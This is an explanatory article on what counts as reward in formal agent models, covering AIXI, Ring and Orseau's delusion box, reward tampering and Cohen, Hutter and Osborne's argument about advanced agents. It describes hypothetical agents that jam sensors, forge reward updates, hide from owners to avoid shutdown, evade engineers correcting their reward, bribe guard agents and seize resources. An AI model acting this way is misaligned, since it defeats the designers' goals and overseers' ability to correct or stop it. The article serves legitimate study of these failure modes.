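# What counts as reward in formal models of agents

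## Agents, histories and the parts of a reward process

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of a system that chooses actions to maximize some quantity. Theorists in artificial intelligence and decision theory use such models to work out what an ideal decision-maker would do, often for agents far too demanding to build. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions, this quantity is called reward.

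Reward can mean the number that reaches the agent, the program that computes the number, or the outcome the programmers hoped the number would track. These meanings rarely need separating for a chess program, because no legal move changes how the game counts a win. A robot's sensors and circuits are part of the world it acts on, so some of its actions may change what the number measures. Since the late 2000s, theorists have proposed agents that maximize different quantities and have argued about what each would do if it could alter its own feedback.

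### Agent, environment, history

In nearly all of these models, the agent outputs an action (a), the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation (o), and the agent acts again. The sequence of all actions and observations so far is the history (h). Most reinforcement learning research adds a strong simplifying assumption, the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full state of the environment and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Theorists of general agents usually drop this assumption. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent meant to succeed across a vast array of environments cannot rely on it, so the agent has to work from whole histories.

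Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of the environment but not of the agent, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Any claim about what "a reinforcement learning agent" would do therefore has to start with a definition of that agent. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define one modeled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized reinforcement learner. A prior ρ, a utility function u and a horizon weighting w describe this agent completely, apart from the actions and observations available to it.

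The prior assigns a probability to every program that might be the environment. Each program takes actions as input and outputs observations. As the history grows, the agent learns only by discarding programs that would have output something other than what it observed. The probability that the next observation is o, written ρ(o | ha), is then the share of the remaining programs' total prior probability that belongs to programs whose next output is o.

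The utility function gives every history a score between 0 and 1. The horizon weighting w(t, k) fixes how much the agent, deciding at time t, cares about the utility that arrives at time k. Two equations tie the three together:

```
v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)
v(h)  = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max_a v(ha)
```

At time t the agent takes the action a with the highest v(ha). The first line averages over the observations that might follow an action, weighting each by its probability. The second line adds the utility of the history so far, weighted by w, to the value of the best continuation; |h| is the number of steps in the history. Each line is defined in terms of the other, so the calculation expands into a tree of possible futures and stops where the weights fall to zero. For their reinforcement learner, Ring and Orseau set w(t, k) to 1 when k − t is at most a constant m, so m = 1 gives a plan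 of two steps.

The recursion can be worked out by hand in a small example. Suppose a robot vacuum cleans either the hall or the kitchen at each step and observes only a dust reading between 0 and 1. Let u(h) be the latest reading, and let the plan cover two steps, both with weight 1. The prior contains two programs, each with probability ½. In both programs the hall always gives a reading of 0.6, but the kitchen always gives 1 in one program and 0 in the other.

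If the robot starts with the hall, it gets 0.6 and learns nothing about the kitchen. For the second step, the hall offers 0.6 again and the kitchen offers ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5, so the best continuation is worth 0.6 and the whole plan 1.2. If it starts with the kitchen, then with probability ½ it reads 1. Only the first program is consistent with that reading, so the robot stays in the kitchen and gets a total of 2. With probability ½ it reads 0, moves to the hall, and ends with 0.6. The average is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.3, so the robot starts with the kitchen. With a horizon of one step, it would have picked the hall, 0.6 against 0.5. The robot explores without an explicit rule to do so because the maximum is taken inside the average, which lets the second choice depend on the result of the first.

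Everything specific to the vacuum's purpose was in u. Ring and Orseau define a reinforcement learner by splitting each observation into a reward number and other information, and setting u(h) to the latest reward. With other choices of u and w, they define agents that seek a fixed goal, correct predictions or new knowledge. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, likewise treat the usual discounted sum of rewards as one of many possible utility functions over histories. The wider class matters because sums of reward cannot express every preference. Abel and colleagues report that a reward function that depends only on the current state and action can capture a preference relation only if the relation satisfies five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, including pairs that a person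 might call incomparable.

A theory that scores whole histories must also say how to score histories that break off, since some programs in the prior may stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 always gives reward 1, while action 2 gives reward 2 but each time carries a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the weight on reward halves at every step, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔. This calculation assumes that a history yields no further reward after it breaks off, which treats the missing probability as a chance of death. They argue that it can as naturally be read as ignorance about what comes next, and the two readings call for different ways of computing expected utility.

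### From the floor to the number

The vacuum's dust reading represented several linked things, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their distinctions apply to the vacuum as follows.

| Part | In the robot vacuum |
|---|---|
| World state (s) | where the dust really is, and everything else about the house |
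| Observation, or sensor reading (o) | what the dust sensor outputs |
| Implemented reward function | the program on the robot's chip that turns readings into a number |
| Reward signal (r) | the number that the program outputs and the agent receives |
| Intended reward function | the scoring of the house that the makers wanted, which pays for clean floors |

The first four are physical, and each depends on the one above it, although the program can also change over time. The intended reward function need not exist anywhere in the machine. It scores world states directly, while the implemented function takes only readings as input.

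Textbooks place this apparatus outside the agent. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), Sutton and Barto count as environment whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to its environment. So does the computation of reward, even when it runs inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The rule is a reasonable way to set up a learning problem, but it does not prevent the agent from affecting the hardware that computes reward. Actions change the environment, so they may indirectly change that hardware too. Everitt and Hutter make a related point that a real machine's surroundings can affect it by routes other than its observations, so an intelligent agent may be able to modify its own reward function indirectly,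 by acting on the world.

### Two kinds of tampering

Reward-function tampering means improperly changing the implemented reward function or the feedback that updates it. For example, a household robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that makes the reward program always return the maximum. Manufacturers also revise reward functions and intend to keep doing so, so a definition of tampering has to separate improper changes from legitimate ones. Everitt and colleagues (2021) therefore start from the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of those conditions fail. By this test, a robot that avoids an engineer who has come to correct its reward function is also tampering, even though it has not changed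 any code.

Input tampering means improperly changing the information that the reward function receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The reward function is intact and computes the correct reward for the position it receives, but that position is false. Here too, some changes are harmless: a camera on a robot's head shows a new scene whenever the head turns. Everitt and colleagues call a change tampering when the agent pushes the relation between the readings and the task-relevant facts outside the range that the designers intended. Their definition refers only to those facts, rather than the whole world state, because of cases like a picture placed in front of a camera. The camera still accurately shows what is in front of it, but no longer provides information about the task.

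Engineers can run the implemented reward function on any string of bits and inspect the output. They can't test the step from world to reading this way, because its input is a state of the world and they can't supply arbitrary worlds.

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. It circled in a small lagoon hitting the same targets, scored well and lost every race. Its sensors and reward program worked as built, but the program had rewarded the wrong thing from the start. The 2017 paper groups this case with sensory errors, such as a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. It models both with a corruption function, which turns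 the true reward of each state into the observed one. In the shower, the function turns every true reward into 1. The 2021 paper classes the boat race as gaming and reserves "tampering" for interference with the reward process itself.

### Which part appears in the equation?

The recursion contains actions, observations, a prior, a utility function and weights. It has no symbol for the state of the world, the implemented reward function or the intended one. The reward signal enters only when the designers include it in the observation and let u return it. The recursion also doesn't mark any action as tampering, so the maximization treats a forged update as an action with predictable effects on u. Everitt and colleagues (2021) note that nobody can identify reward-function tampering in a standard Markov decision process until someone has labelled part of the environment as a reward function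 and stated the conditions that were supposed to hold.

The agent's behavior therefore depends on what its designers use as u, and theorists have tried several candidates. The simplest is the reward number the agent receives. A second is a fixed function of everything the agent has done and observed, and a third is the value that the current reward function would assign to future events. The designers can also define u over the agent's own model of the world, or assume a utility function that the agent must infer, with reward as evidence about it.

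The choice makes no difference to what the agent does if two conditions hold. The implemented function must give each reading the same score that the intended function gives the state behind it, and no action can change the sensor or the program. Then the number received, the score that the original program assigns to the readings, and the score that the designers would assign to the world are equal at every step. Their sums are therefore equal along every history, so agents that maximize any of them rank the available actions identically. The boat race violates the first condition, and tampering is possible even if only the second is violated.

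The vacuum shows the split. Let its reward program pass the dust reading straight through as the reward signal, and let the reading equal the dust the robot has removed in that step. Now add two actions, which the robot can take at the first step only; at the second step it can still choose only between the hall and the kitchen. The robot can jam its sensor with fluff, after which the sensor always reads 1, or it can install a forged update, after which the program always outputs 1. Both take effect at once, neither cleans anything, and the prior contains their effects with certainty. The two-step values of each first action are then:

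| First action | Reward signal | Original program applied to the readings | Dust removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the hall | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Jam the sensor | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Install a forged update | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 0.6 entries come from a first step that removes no dust and a second step in the hall. When only the options in the first two rows are available, all three agents clean the kitchen, so an observer could not tell them apart. When all four are available, an agent that maximizes the signal gains as much from the forged update as from the jammed sensor. An agent that applies the original program to its readings has no reason to forge the update, because the readings stay accurate and the original program scores them low, but it still jams the sensor. The agent in the last column keeps cleaning.

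That last column is difficult to define because the amount of dust removed is a fact about the world, while the history contains only actions and readings. The history does record that the robot jammed its sensor, so a function of the whole history could ignore every later reading. Everitt and Hutter's general method for converting the designers' utility over world states into a utility over histories is to take its expected value given the history. They compute that expectation with the probabilities of the true environment, but the agent has only its prior.

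## Reward as a number the agent receives

In the vacuum example, an agent that maximizes the reward signal gets 2 from a jammed sensor or a forged update, but only 1.3 from actually cleaning. The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 as a standard for reinforcement learning in an environment the agent does not know in advance.

### AIXI's equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that fits on one line. With the last factor written out separately, the action at step k is:

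```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
```

Each input to the agent, called a percept, is a pair made up of an observation o and a reward r. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program q that might be the environment has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. W is the total weight of all the programs that would have produced one particular history.

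This is the prior ρ from the general recursion with its weights filled in, and programs that contradict the history drop out of W as before. The bracket is the sum of rewards from the current step to the last step, m, and the alternating max and Σ are the recursion written out in full. W is not quite a probability because it isn't divided by the total weight of the surviving programs, but that total is the same for every action, so dividing by it would not change the choice.

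Hutter describes AIXI as a definition rather than an algorithm, because no computer can evaluate the sum over all programs exactly. He reports that one scaled-down approximation learned Pacman and Kuhn poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### Why only the arriving number counts

Apart from its weight, a program affects AIXI's equation only through its outputs. Suppose two programs output the same percepts for every possible sequence of actions, but one simulates a spotless house with a working dust sensor and the other a filthy house with a jammed one. The equation adds their weights together, and no other term depends on which program is running, so AIXI is indifferent between the two houses.

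AIXI can still have detailed beliefs about what lies behind the number. Many of the surviving programs may simulate a house, a sensor and an owner. These simulations affect AIXI's choice of action because they help to predict later values of r, and an accurate model of the owner's wishes is useful for the same reason as an accurate model of the wiring.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues against reinforcement learning on the ground that a general reinforcement learner, which he calls AI-RL, keeps reward as its final goal however its trainers train it. If they tie reward to something people want, the agent will pursue that thing as a means to reward. In AIXI's equation, training changes which programs survive in W but not the sum of rewards (r_k + … + r_m). After ten thousand steps of reward for clean floors, a robot has learned that cleaning has led to reward so far. If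 it later finds a route to a higher total that involves no cleaning, the equation selects that route.

Hutter's 2012 article is more hopeful about whether an agent would hack its own reward system. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards from a teacher. He asks whether it would hack its reward system, as people take drugs, and answers "Likely no", because the robot would die and its long-term reward would therefore be small. He also cites Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box, which reaches a different conclusion. He raises the possibility that the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, but doesn't say whether it would.

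Hutter's "no" depends on what happens after the hack. Suppose the vacuum plans over 2,000 steps and receives 0.6 per step for cleaning the hall, a total of 1,200. Jamming the sensor gives it 1 per step, but after 100 steps the owner notices and switches it off for good. The total is then only 100, so Hutter's answer holds. But if the vacuum can first spend 50 unrewarded steps locking itself in a cupboard with its charger, where the owner cannot reach it, jamming yields 1,950, more than cleaning does. Dewey argues more generally that an agent that rewards itself does not become passive, because it has reason to gather resources and protect the channel that delivers its reward.

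### What the agent has to believe first

In these calculations, the robot knows exactly what jamming does. AIXI starts without that knowledge and can't get it from ordinary operation, because the reading matches the amount of dust removed at every step.

Suppose two programs remain. In the dust program, reward equals the dust actually removed. In the sensor program, which is the true one, reward equals the sensor reading. Let the sensor program be 10 bits longer, so the odds against it are 1,024 to 1, and ignore the owner. If the dust program is right, the robot loses 0.6 by jamming, because it wastes a step, receives no reward and goes back to the hall. If the sensor program is right, it gains 0.4 at every step by jamming. Over n steps, jamming has the higher expected reward when 0.4 · n > 0.6 · 1,024, or n > 1,536.

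A robot that plans 1,000 steps ahead therefore keeps cleaning, while one that plans 2,000 steps ahead tries jamming the sensor, finds that this gives more reward and never cleans again. Each extra bit in the sensor program doubles how far ahead the robot must plan before it tries the jam, and at 30 extra bits that is about 1.6 billion steps. The robot can also learn by accident, since if a ball of fluff lands on the sensor and a reward of 1 follows while the floor stays dirty, it can rule out the dust program without giving up any reward to test it.

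An agent that maximizes the number it receives will tamper with its reward only if three conditions hold. It must give some weight to the hypothesis that tampering would increase the number, have a way to test that hypothesis, and plan far enough ahead for the gain to outweigh what it loses by tampering.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that capable agents will usually meet such conditions. They claim that any agent that learns its goal from observations can never tell the message from the thing the message refers to. Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

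In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as reward. The number is correct by stipulation, which removes the difficulty of specifying a goal. Two models explain all past rewards equally well: a distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera records.

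The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, because that is how the engineers wired the system, and this result refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model in favor of the distal one. Once the agent acts on the proximal model, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering, which is input tampering.

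The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen describes circumstances in which most of them would fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a policy can do well without such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | A pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst of its plausible models |
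| It has no large built-in bias in favor of the distal model | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model with a computer and a planet in it |
| Experiments to separate the models are cheap | An agent that counts only its next few rewards |
| With a rich enough set of actions, securing the channel is possible | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about reward before the operator leaves |
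| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in a contest that it can win | An agent hardly more capable than the people who oversee it |

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by construction. Its hypotheses include every program, and taking the max inside the average makes it gather information exactly when the expected benefit outweighs the reward it gives up. The assumption about bias corresponds to the extra bits in the vacuum calculation, and the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward corresponds to n.

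The argument depends mostly on the assumption about bias. Cohen defends it by arguing that an agent doing useful work in the world already has to model cameras, computers and infrastructure, so the proximal model adds little to what it must represent anyway. One of his interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times in training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid, so that the agent would learn the difference. Cohen replied that the proximal model then becomes "what the camera sees, unless the button is pressed", which also fits the new data. The extra clause makes the model longer, though, and he would like to see whether designers could lengthen it enough for the agent to ignore it. His argument doesn't specify how much longer it would have to be, and in the vacuum's case the answer depended on the horizon.

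Another reply is that the agent could set one memory cell to its maximum and leave the world alone. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut the machine down, so a hack without protection does not maximize long-run reward. The agent also has no natural stopping point, because an action that cuts the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises the expected total. He gives defense against comets as an example. Using energy does not lower the total unless the designers add a penalty for it. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the paper for a general audience, says such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

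Cohen doubts that using other agents as guards would help if they also maximize reward, because the stronger agent can offer each guard maximal reward forever in exchange for not raising an alarm. He also thinks it would be unstable to set two equally matched agents against each other, with one rewarded for thwarting the other, since any small advantage would settle the contest. His argument about guards assumes that they also meet the conditions for tampering. An agent with a horizon of an hour has little use for an offer of reward forever, though Cohen warns that even a short-horizon agent might gain by stopping the clock that ends its hour.

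Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that reinforcement learning yields an agent that seeks reward. It concerns the policies produced by one family of training algorithms. AIXI seeks reward by definition, so the objection bears on whether AIXI is a good model of such policies. Cohen answers with a thought experiment in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can intervene on that observation.

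Cohen grants that power-seeking need not come from the reward channel, since an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power to make sure that the box's number goes up. With the magic box, that would be good by stipulation. If the reward came from a person typing in how satisfied they are, the distal model would restrain the agent, since the person might not be satisfied with a takeover.

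Hutter answered "likely no" in 2012 and co-authored the 2022 paper. The two answers are compatible because the earlier one concerned a hack that kills the agent. More recently, in their paper on utility functions for AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that whatever rewards its creators chose to give, AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at their expense.

### An agent outside its own world

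In AIXI's equation, the programs q compute everything outside the agent, and the maximization that picks the actions is not part of any of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but whose thinking is not part of the game.

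The reward comes from outside the agent, so the sensor, the reward program and the wire that carries the number all belong to the world AIXI models. AIXI can predict what happens if it alters them, so the argument that it would tamper with its reward still holds. But it can't fully predict the effect of breaking the processor that does the maximizing, because the equation maximizes over every future action up to step m, as if the agent were certain to be there to choose. If the vacuum falls down the stairs and breaks its processor, no program represents that event as leaving it unable to choose.

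The nearest substitutes are programs in which reward drops to 0 whatever the robot does, and programs that stop producing output, which can be read as a chance of death. A robot that gives these enough weight will avoid the stairs. But it cannot confirm them from its own history, because it would not survive the first such fall, so the evidence must come by analogy, for example from other machines it has seen break. The claim that AIXI would guard its reward channel is therefore better supported than the claim that it would guard its hardware.

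AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. Its hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approach their probabilities from below, but AIXI itself is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI. Guarantees that AIXI learns to predict its environment assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, so they don't apply to two AIXIs that compete or cooperate for reward.

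Theorists have tried several repairs. Reflective AIXI, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the hypotheses access to a special oracle, which puts the agent and its environments on the same level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Orseau and Ring went furthest, modeling the agent as just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI change what the agent can predict, but the agent still maximizes reward.

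They analyze the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal distribution for the whole history, so the same programs explain both the agent's actions and its percepts, and an action counts as evidence about which program is running. They test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward is 1 or 0 and always copies the agent's last action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the correct rewards shrinks towards 0, whereas under AIXI's ordinary prior it never falls below a fixed positive constant.

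A standard correction improves joint AIXI's predictions by rescaling them so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1. The predictions then become correct in the limit in every deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover, whatever the actions. The negative result relies on an adversary picking a sequence of actions that no program can compute. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce such a sequence, so whether the agent would learn to act well in reasonable environments is still an open problem.

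## The delusion box

Ring and Orseau placed a device for falsifying observations in an agent's environment and assumed that the agent knew about it. They asked whether agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge would use the device on themselves, and concluded that only the knowledge-seeker would not keep deceiving itself. According to the encyclopedia on the community site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Eleven years after Ring and Orseau, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a capable agent would find out how to interfere with its reward, which Ring and Orseau had assumed.

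### A box between the world and the agent

Ring and Orseau split everything outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which takes an action and returns a true observation. The delusion box takes the true observation and outputs the one that the agent receives. The agent writes the program that the box runs, so each of its actions has two components:

```
a_t = ⟨d_t, aᵉ_t⟩     d_t:  program for the box
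                      aᵉ_t: action on the inner environment
o_t = d_t(oᵉ_t)       oᵉ_t: true observation
                      o_t:  observation the agent receives
```

At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. For the robot vacuum, aᵉ could be "clean the kitchen" while d, in the same step, replaces whatever the dust sensor outputs with 1. In the earlier example, the vacuum had to give up a step of cleaning to jam its sensor. With the box it doesn't, because it can program the box and act on the world at the same time.

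The inner environment does not receive d, so it cannot react to what the agent does to its own inputs. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two components, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough for P(DB), its estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, to be as high as their arguments need.

The box is the last link between the dusty floor and the agent, so the model treats a vacuum that covers its sensor and one that rewrites its reward program the same way. In both cases, the box changes the number the agent receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers a variant in which the delusion function is part of the state of the world, so the agent changes it through ordinary actions such as moving a limb. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) calls the box in a sense a formalization of wireheading, a term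 that comes from experiments on rats that stopped eating so that they could keep stimulating the pleasure centers of their own brains.

### Four agents

All four agents use the recursion from the first section and differ only in their utility function u and horizon weighting w.

| Agent | Utility of a history h | Weight on step k, deciding at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, which is part of the latest observation | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
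| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations so far satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k), which halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once. The prediction-seeker can, for instance, name whichever next observation is most probable under ρ. The knowledge-seeker maximizes −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that would have produced the history h. Each program it rules out lowers ρ(h), so it steers toward observations that rule out as much prior weight as possible. Its utility is negative, outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau set for utility functions, but adding 1 would fix this without changing any choice.

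Each agent also has an "optimal" counterpart that already knows the true environment and uses that knowledge to predict what will follow each action. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agents to converge on these counterparts. Some of their claims, including those about knowledge and survival, concern only the counterparts.

### When the reward learner starts using the box

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace its reward with 1, the maximum. It has to weigh this against the chance that no box exists. Let r̄ be the average reward per step that it expects without the box, and write P for P(DB). Ring and Orseau bound the two options, here per step:

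```
using the box:      more than  P · 1
not using the box:  less than  P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

The agent uses the box once
    P > P · r̄ + 1 − P
    P · (2 − r̄) > 1
    P > 1 / (2 − r̄)
```

An agent whose honest reward averages 0.5 uses the box by the time P passes 0.67. If the honest average is 0.8, this bound rises to 0.83, because the agent has less to gain. At r̄ = 1 the bound is 1, because the box cannot increase the agent's reward.

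The agent may try the box sooner than this, because both bounds are biased against the box. They count the agent's reward as zero if it programs a box that does not exist, and as perfect if it acts honestly in a world without one. If programming a nonexistent box instead has no effect, the agent still earns r̄, and using the box is worth P + (1 − P) · r̄. This exceeds r̄ for any P above zero, so the agent tries the box as soon as it gives the idea any credence. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) adds another reason for an early attempt, which is that an ordinary Bayesian agent gains from the experiment itself, as with the vacuum that tried jamming its sensor.

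*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) includes a small simulation of this choice. An AIXI-style agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile let the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward read as the largest number the software could handle, about 10^16, compared with an ordinary reward of 100. The agent searched normally until the second tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight there and did nothing useful afterwards. The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The agent headed for the second tile before ever standing on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect, just as Ring and Orseau assume that their agent already believes in the box.

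### Goals and predictions

A goal-seeking agent aims for certain observations, and the box can produce them directly. Suppose the vacuum's goal is four consecutive sensor reports of "clean". Reaching this goal by cleaning takes ten actions, six to clean and four to receive the reports. The box lets the vacuum write the four reports itself, starting immediately.

Since each step of delay halves the weight, the honest plan is worth at most 2^(−10), whether or not a box exists. Using the box is worth at least P · 2^(−4), so the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 1/64, about 1.6%. In general, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(|o⁺| − l), if not sooner, where |o⁺| is the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal and l is the number of actions that the honest route takes. If l is only one more than |o⁺|, the threshold rises to one half. If l is no greater than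 |o⁺|, the agent gains nothing from the box.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because the world is hard to learn. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining prior weight, so an agent makes up to roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes while learning an environment q. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−1,000), and all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−20). The agent needs about 20 mistakes to become confident that a box exists, but up to 1,000 to learn the whole environment. Ring and Orseau argue that once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will program the box to output something predictable. For example, it can make the box output only zeros and then predict zeros, which avoids up to 980 further mistakes.

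This argument holds only if the agent learns about the box before it has learned the rest of the world. If the world were so simple that the agent already predicted it perfectly, the box would prevent no mistakes, and the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

The three deluded agents also differ in how much of the world they can still observe. The reward learner changes only the reward in its observation. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world, and Ring and Orseau consider these two closer to human drug users.

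### Why the knowledge-seeker looks at the world

The knowledge-seeker can program the box too, but it learns nothing from output that it dictated. Every environment with a box would have returned the same zeros, so the agent can't use them to distinguish these environments. With the weights above, using the box can lower ρ(h) to 2^(−20) at best. To push it toward 2^(−1,000), the agent has to observe the inner environment, which it can't do while the box is overwriting its observations.

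Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not *consistently* use the box. This leaves room for occasional use, since finding out whether a box exists is also knowledge. They say only that they expect similar behavior from the learning version. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives this expectation some support, at least for two later definitions of a knowledge-seeker. It reports that in every deterministic environment a computer can simulate, both are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that they eventually do as well as the best possible agent.

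Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best suited for artificial general intelligence. But their agent equates knowledge with improbable observations, so it would also seek random static, which is just as improbable. Later work therefore distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which seek improbable observations, from information-seeking agents, which seek observations that change their beliefs about which environment they are in.

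*AIXIjs* includes a test that distinguishes these agents. A tile next to the agent's starting position emits random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents, one with a utility of almost the same form as Ring and Orseau's, stopped exploring and watched the tile. The information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze.

According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two definitions coincide when every candidate environment is deterministic, as in Ring and Orseau's model. A source of static then corresponds to a huge collection of programs, each with its own fixed sequence of bits, and every bit that arrives rules out half of them. An agent that watches the static is doing what its definition requires, though nobody would call the result knowledge. The delusion box can't serve as a source of static, because d is only a function of the true observation. But an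 agent that could write a box program with access to real randomness might use the box.

Hibbard objects on more practical grounds that the knowledge-seeker's utility and horizon functions are very specialized, and that designers want agents that do other things without deluding themselves. A knowledge-seeking vacuum has no reason to clean a floor once it knows how dirty the floor is.

### An environment that can rewrite the agent

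So far the agents cannot die, so they risk nothing by using the box. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), lets the environment read the agent's code but not change it. The second half of the delusion box paper lets it do both. The agent's code now sits inside the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. Each action has a third component, the code the agent proposes for its next step, and each observation includes the code c that the environment returns, which may be different.

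In the recursion, the action that the returned code would choose now replaces the maximum over the agent's own next actions:

```
v(h, a) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · [ w(t, |h'|) · u(h') + v(h', c(h')) ]     with h' = hao
```

The model can therefore represent a vacuum that falls down the stairs and breaks its processor, after which c is a program that no longer plans. AIXI's equation could not represent this.

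Ring and Orseau's example of such a program is the simpleton, which always takes the same action, sets the box to output 0 and proposes itself as the next code. The name comes from the companion paper's Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, on condition that the agent permanently gives up its ability to choose. An agent that maximizes utility accepts if the offer is real, and does very badly if it wrongly believes the offer is real.

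Ring and Orseau then define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original code and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as exploring seems safe, and they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring for good. For example, an environment might delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restore it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it can't discover whether the action later becomes harmless.

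The main result of this second stage is that, in a special case, the optimal reward learner behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The argument is short. While the reward learner is running its own code, it sets the box to output a reward of 1, and it receives 1. If the environment has replaced it with the simpleton, the box outputs 0, and the reward is 0. Reward is thus 1 exactly when the original code is running, which is the survival agent's utility function, and the two agents already have the same horizon weighting. (Ring and Orseau define survival by the code after each step but argue about the code before it. The slip shifts the end of the plan by one step and does no other damage.)

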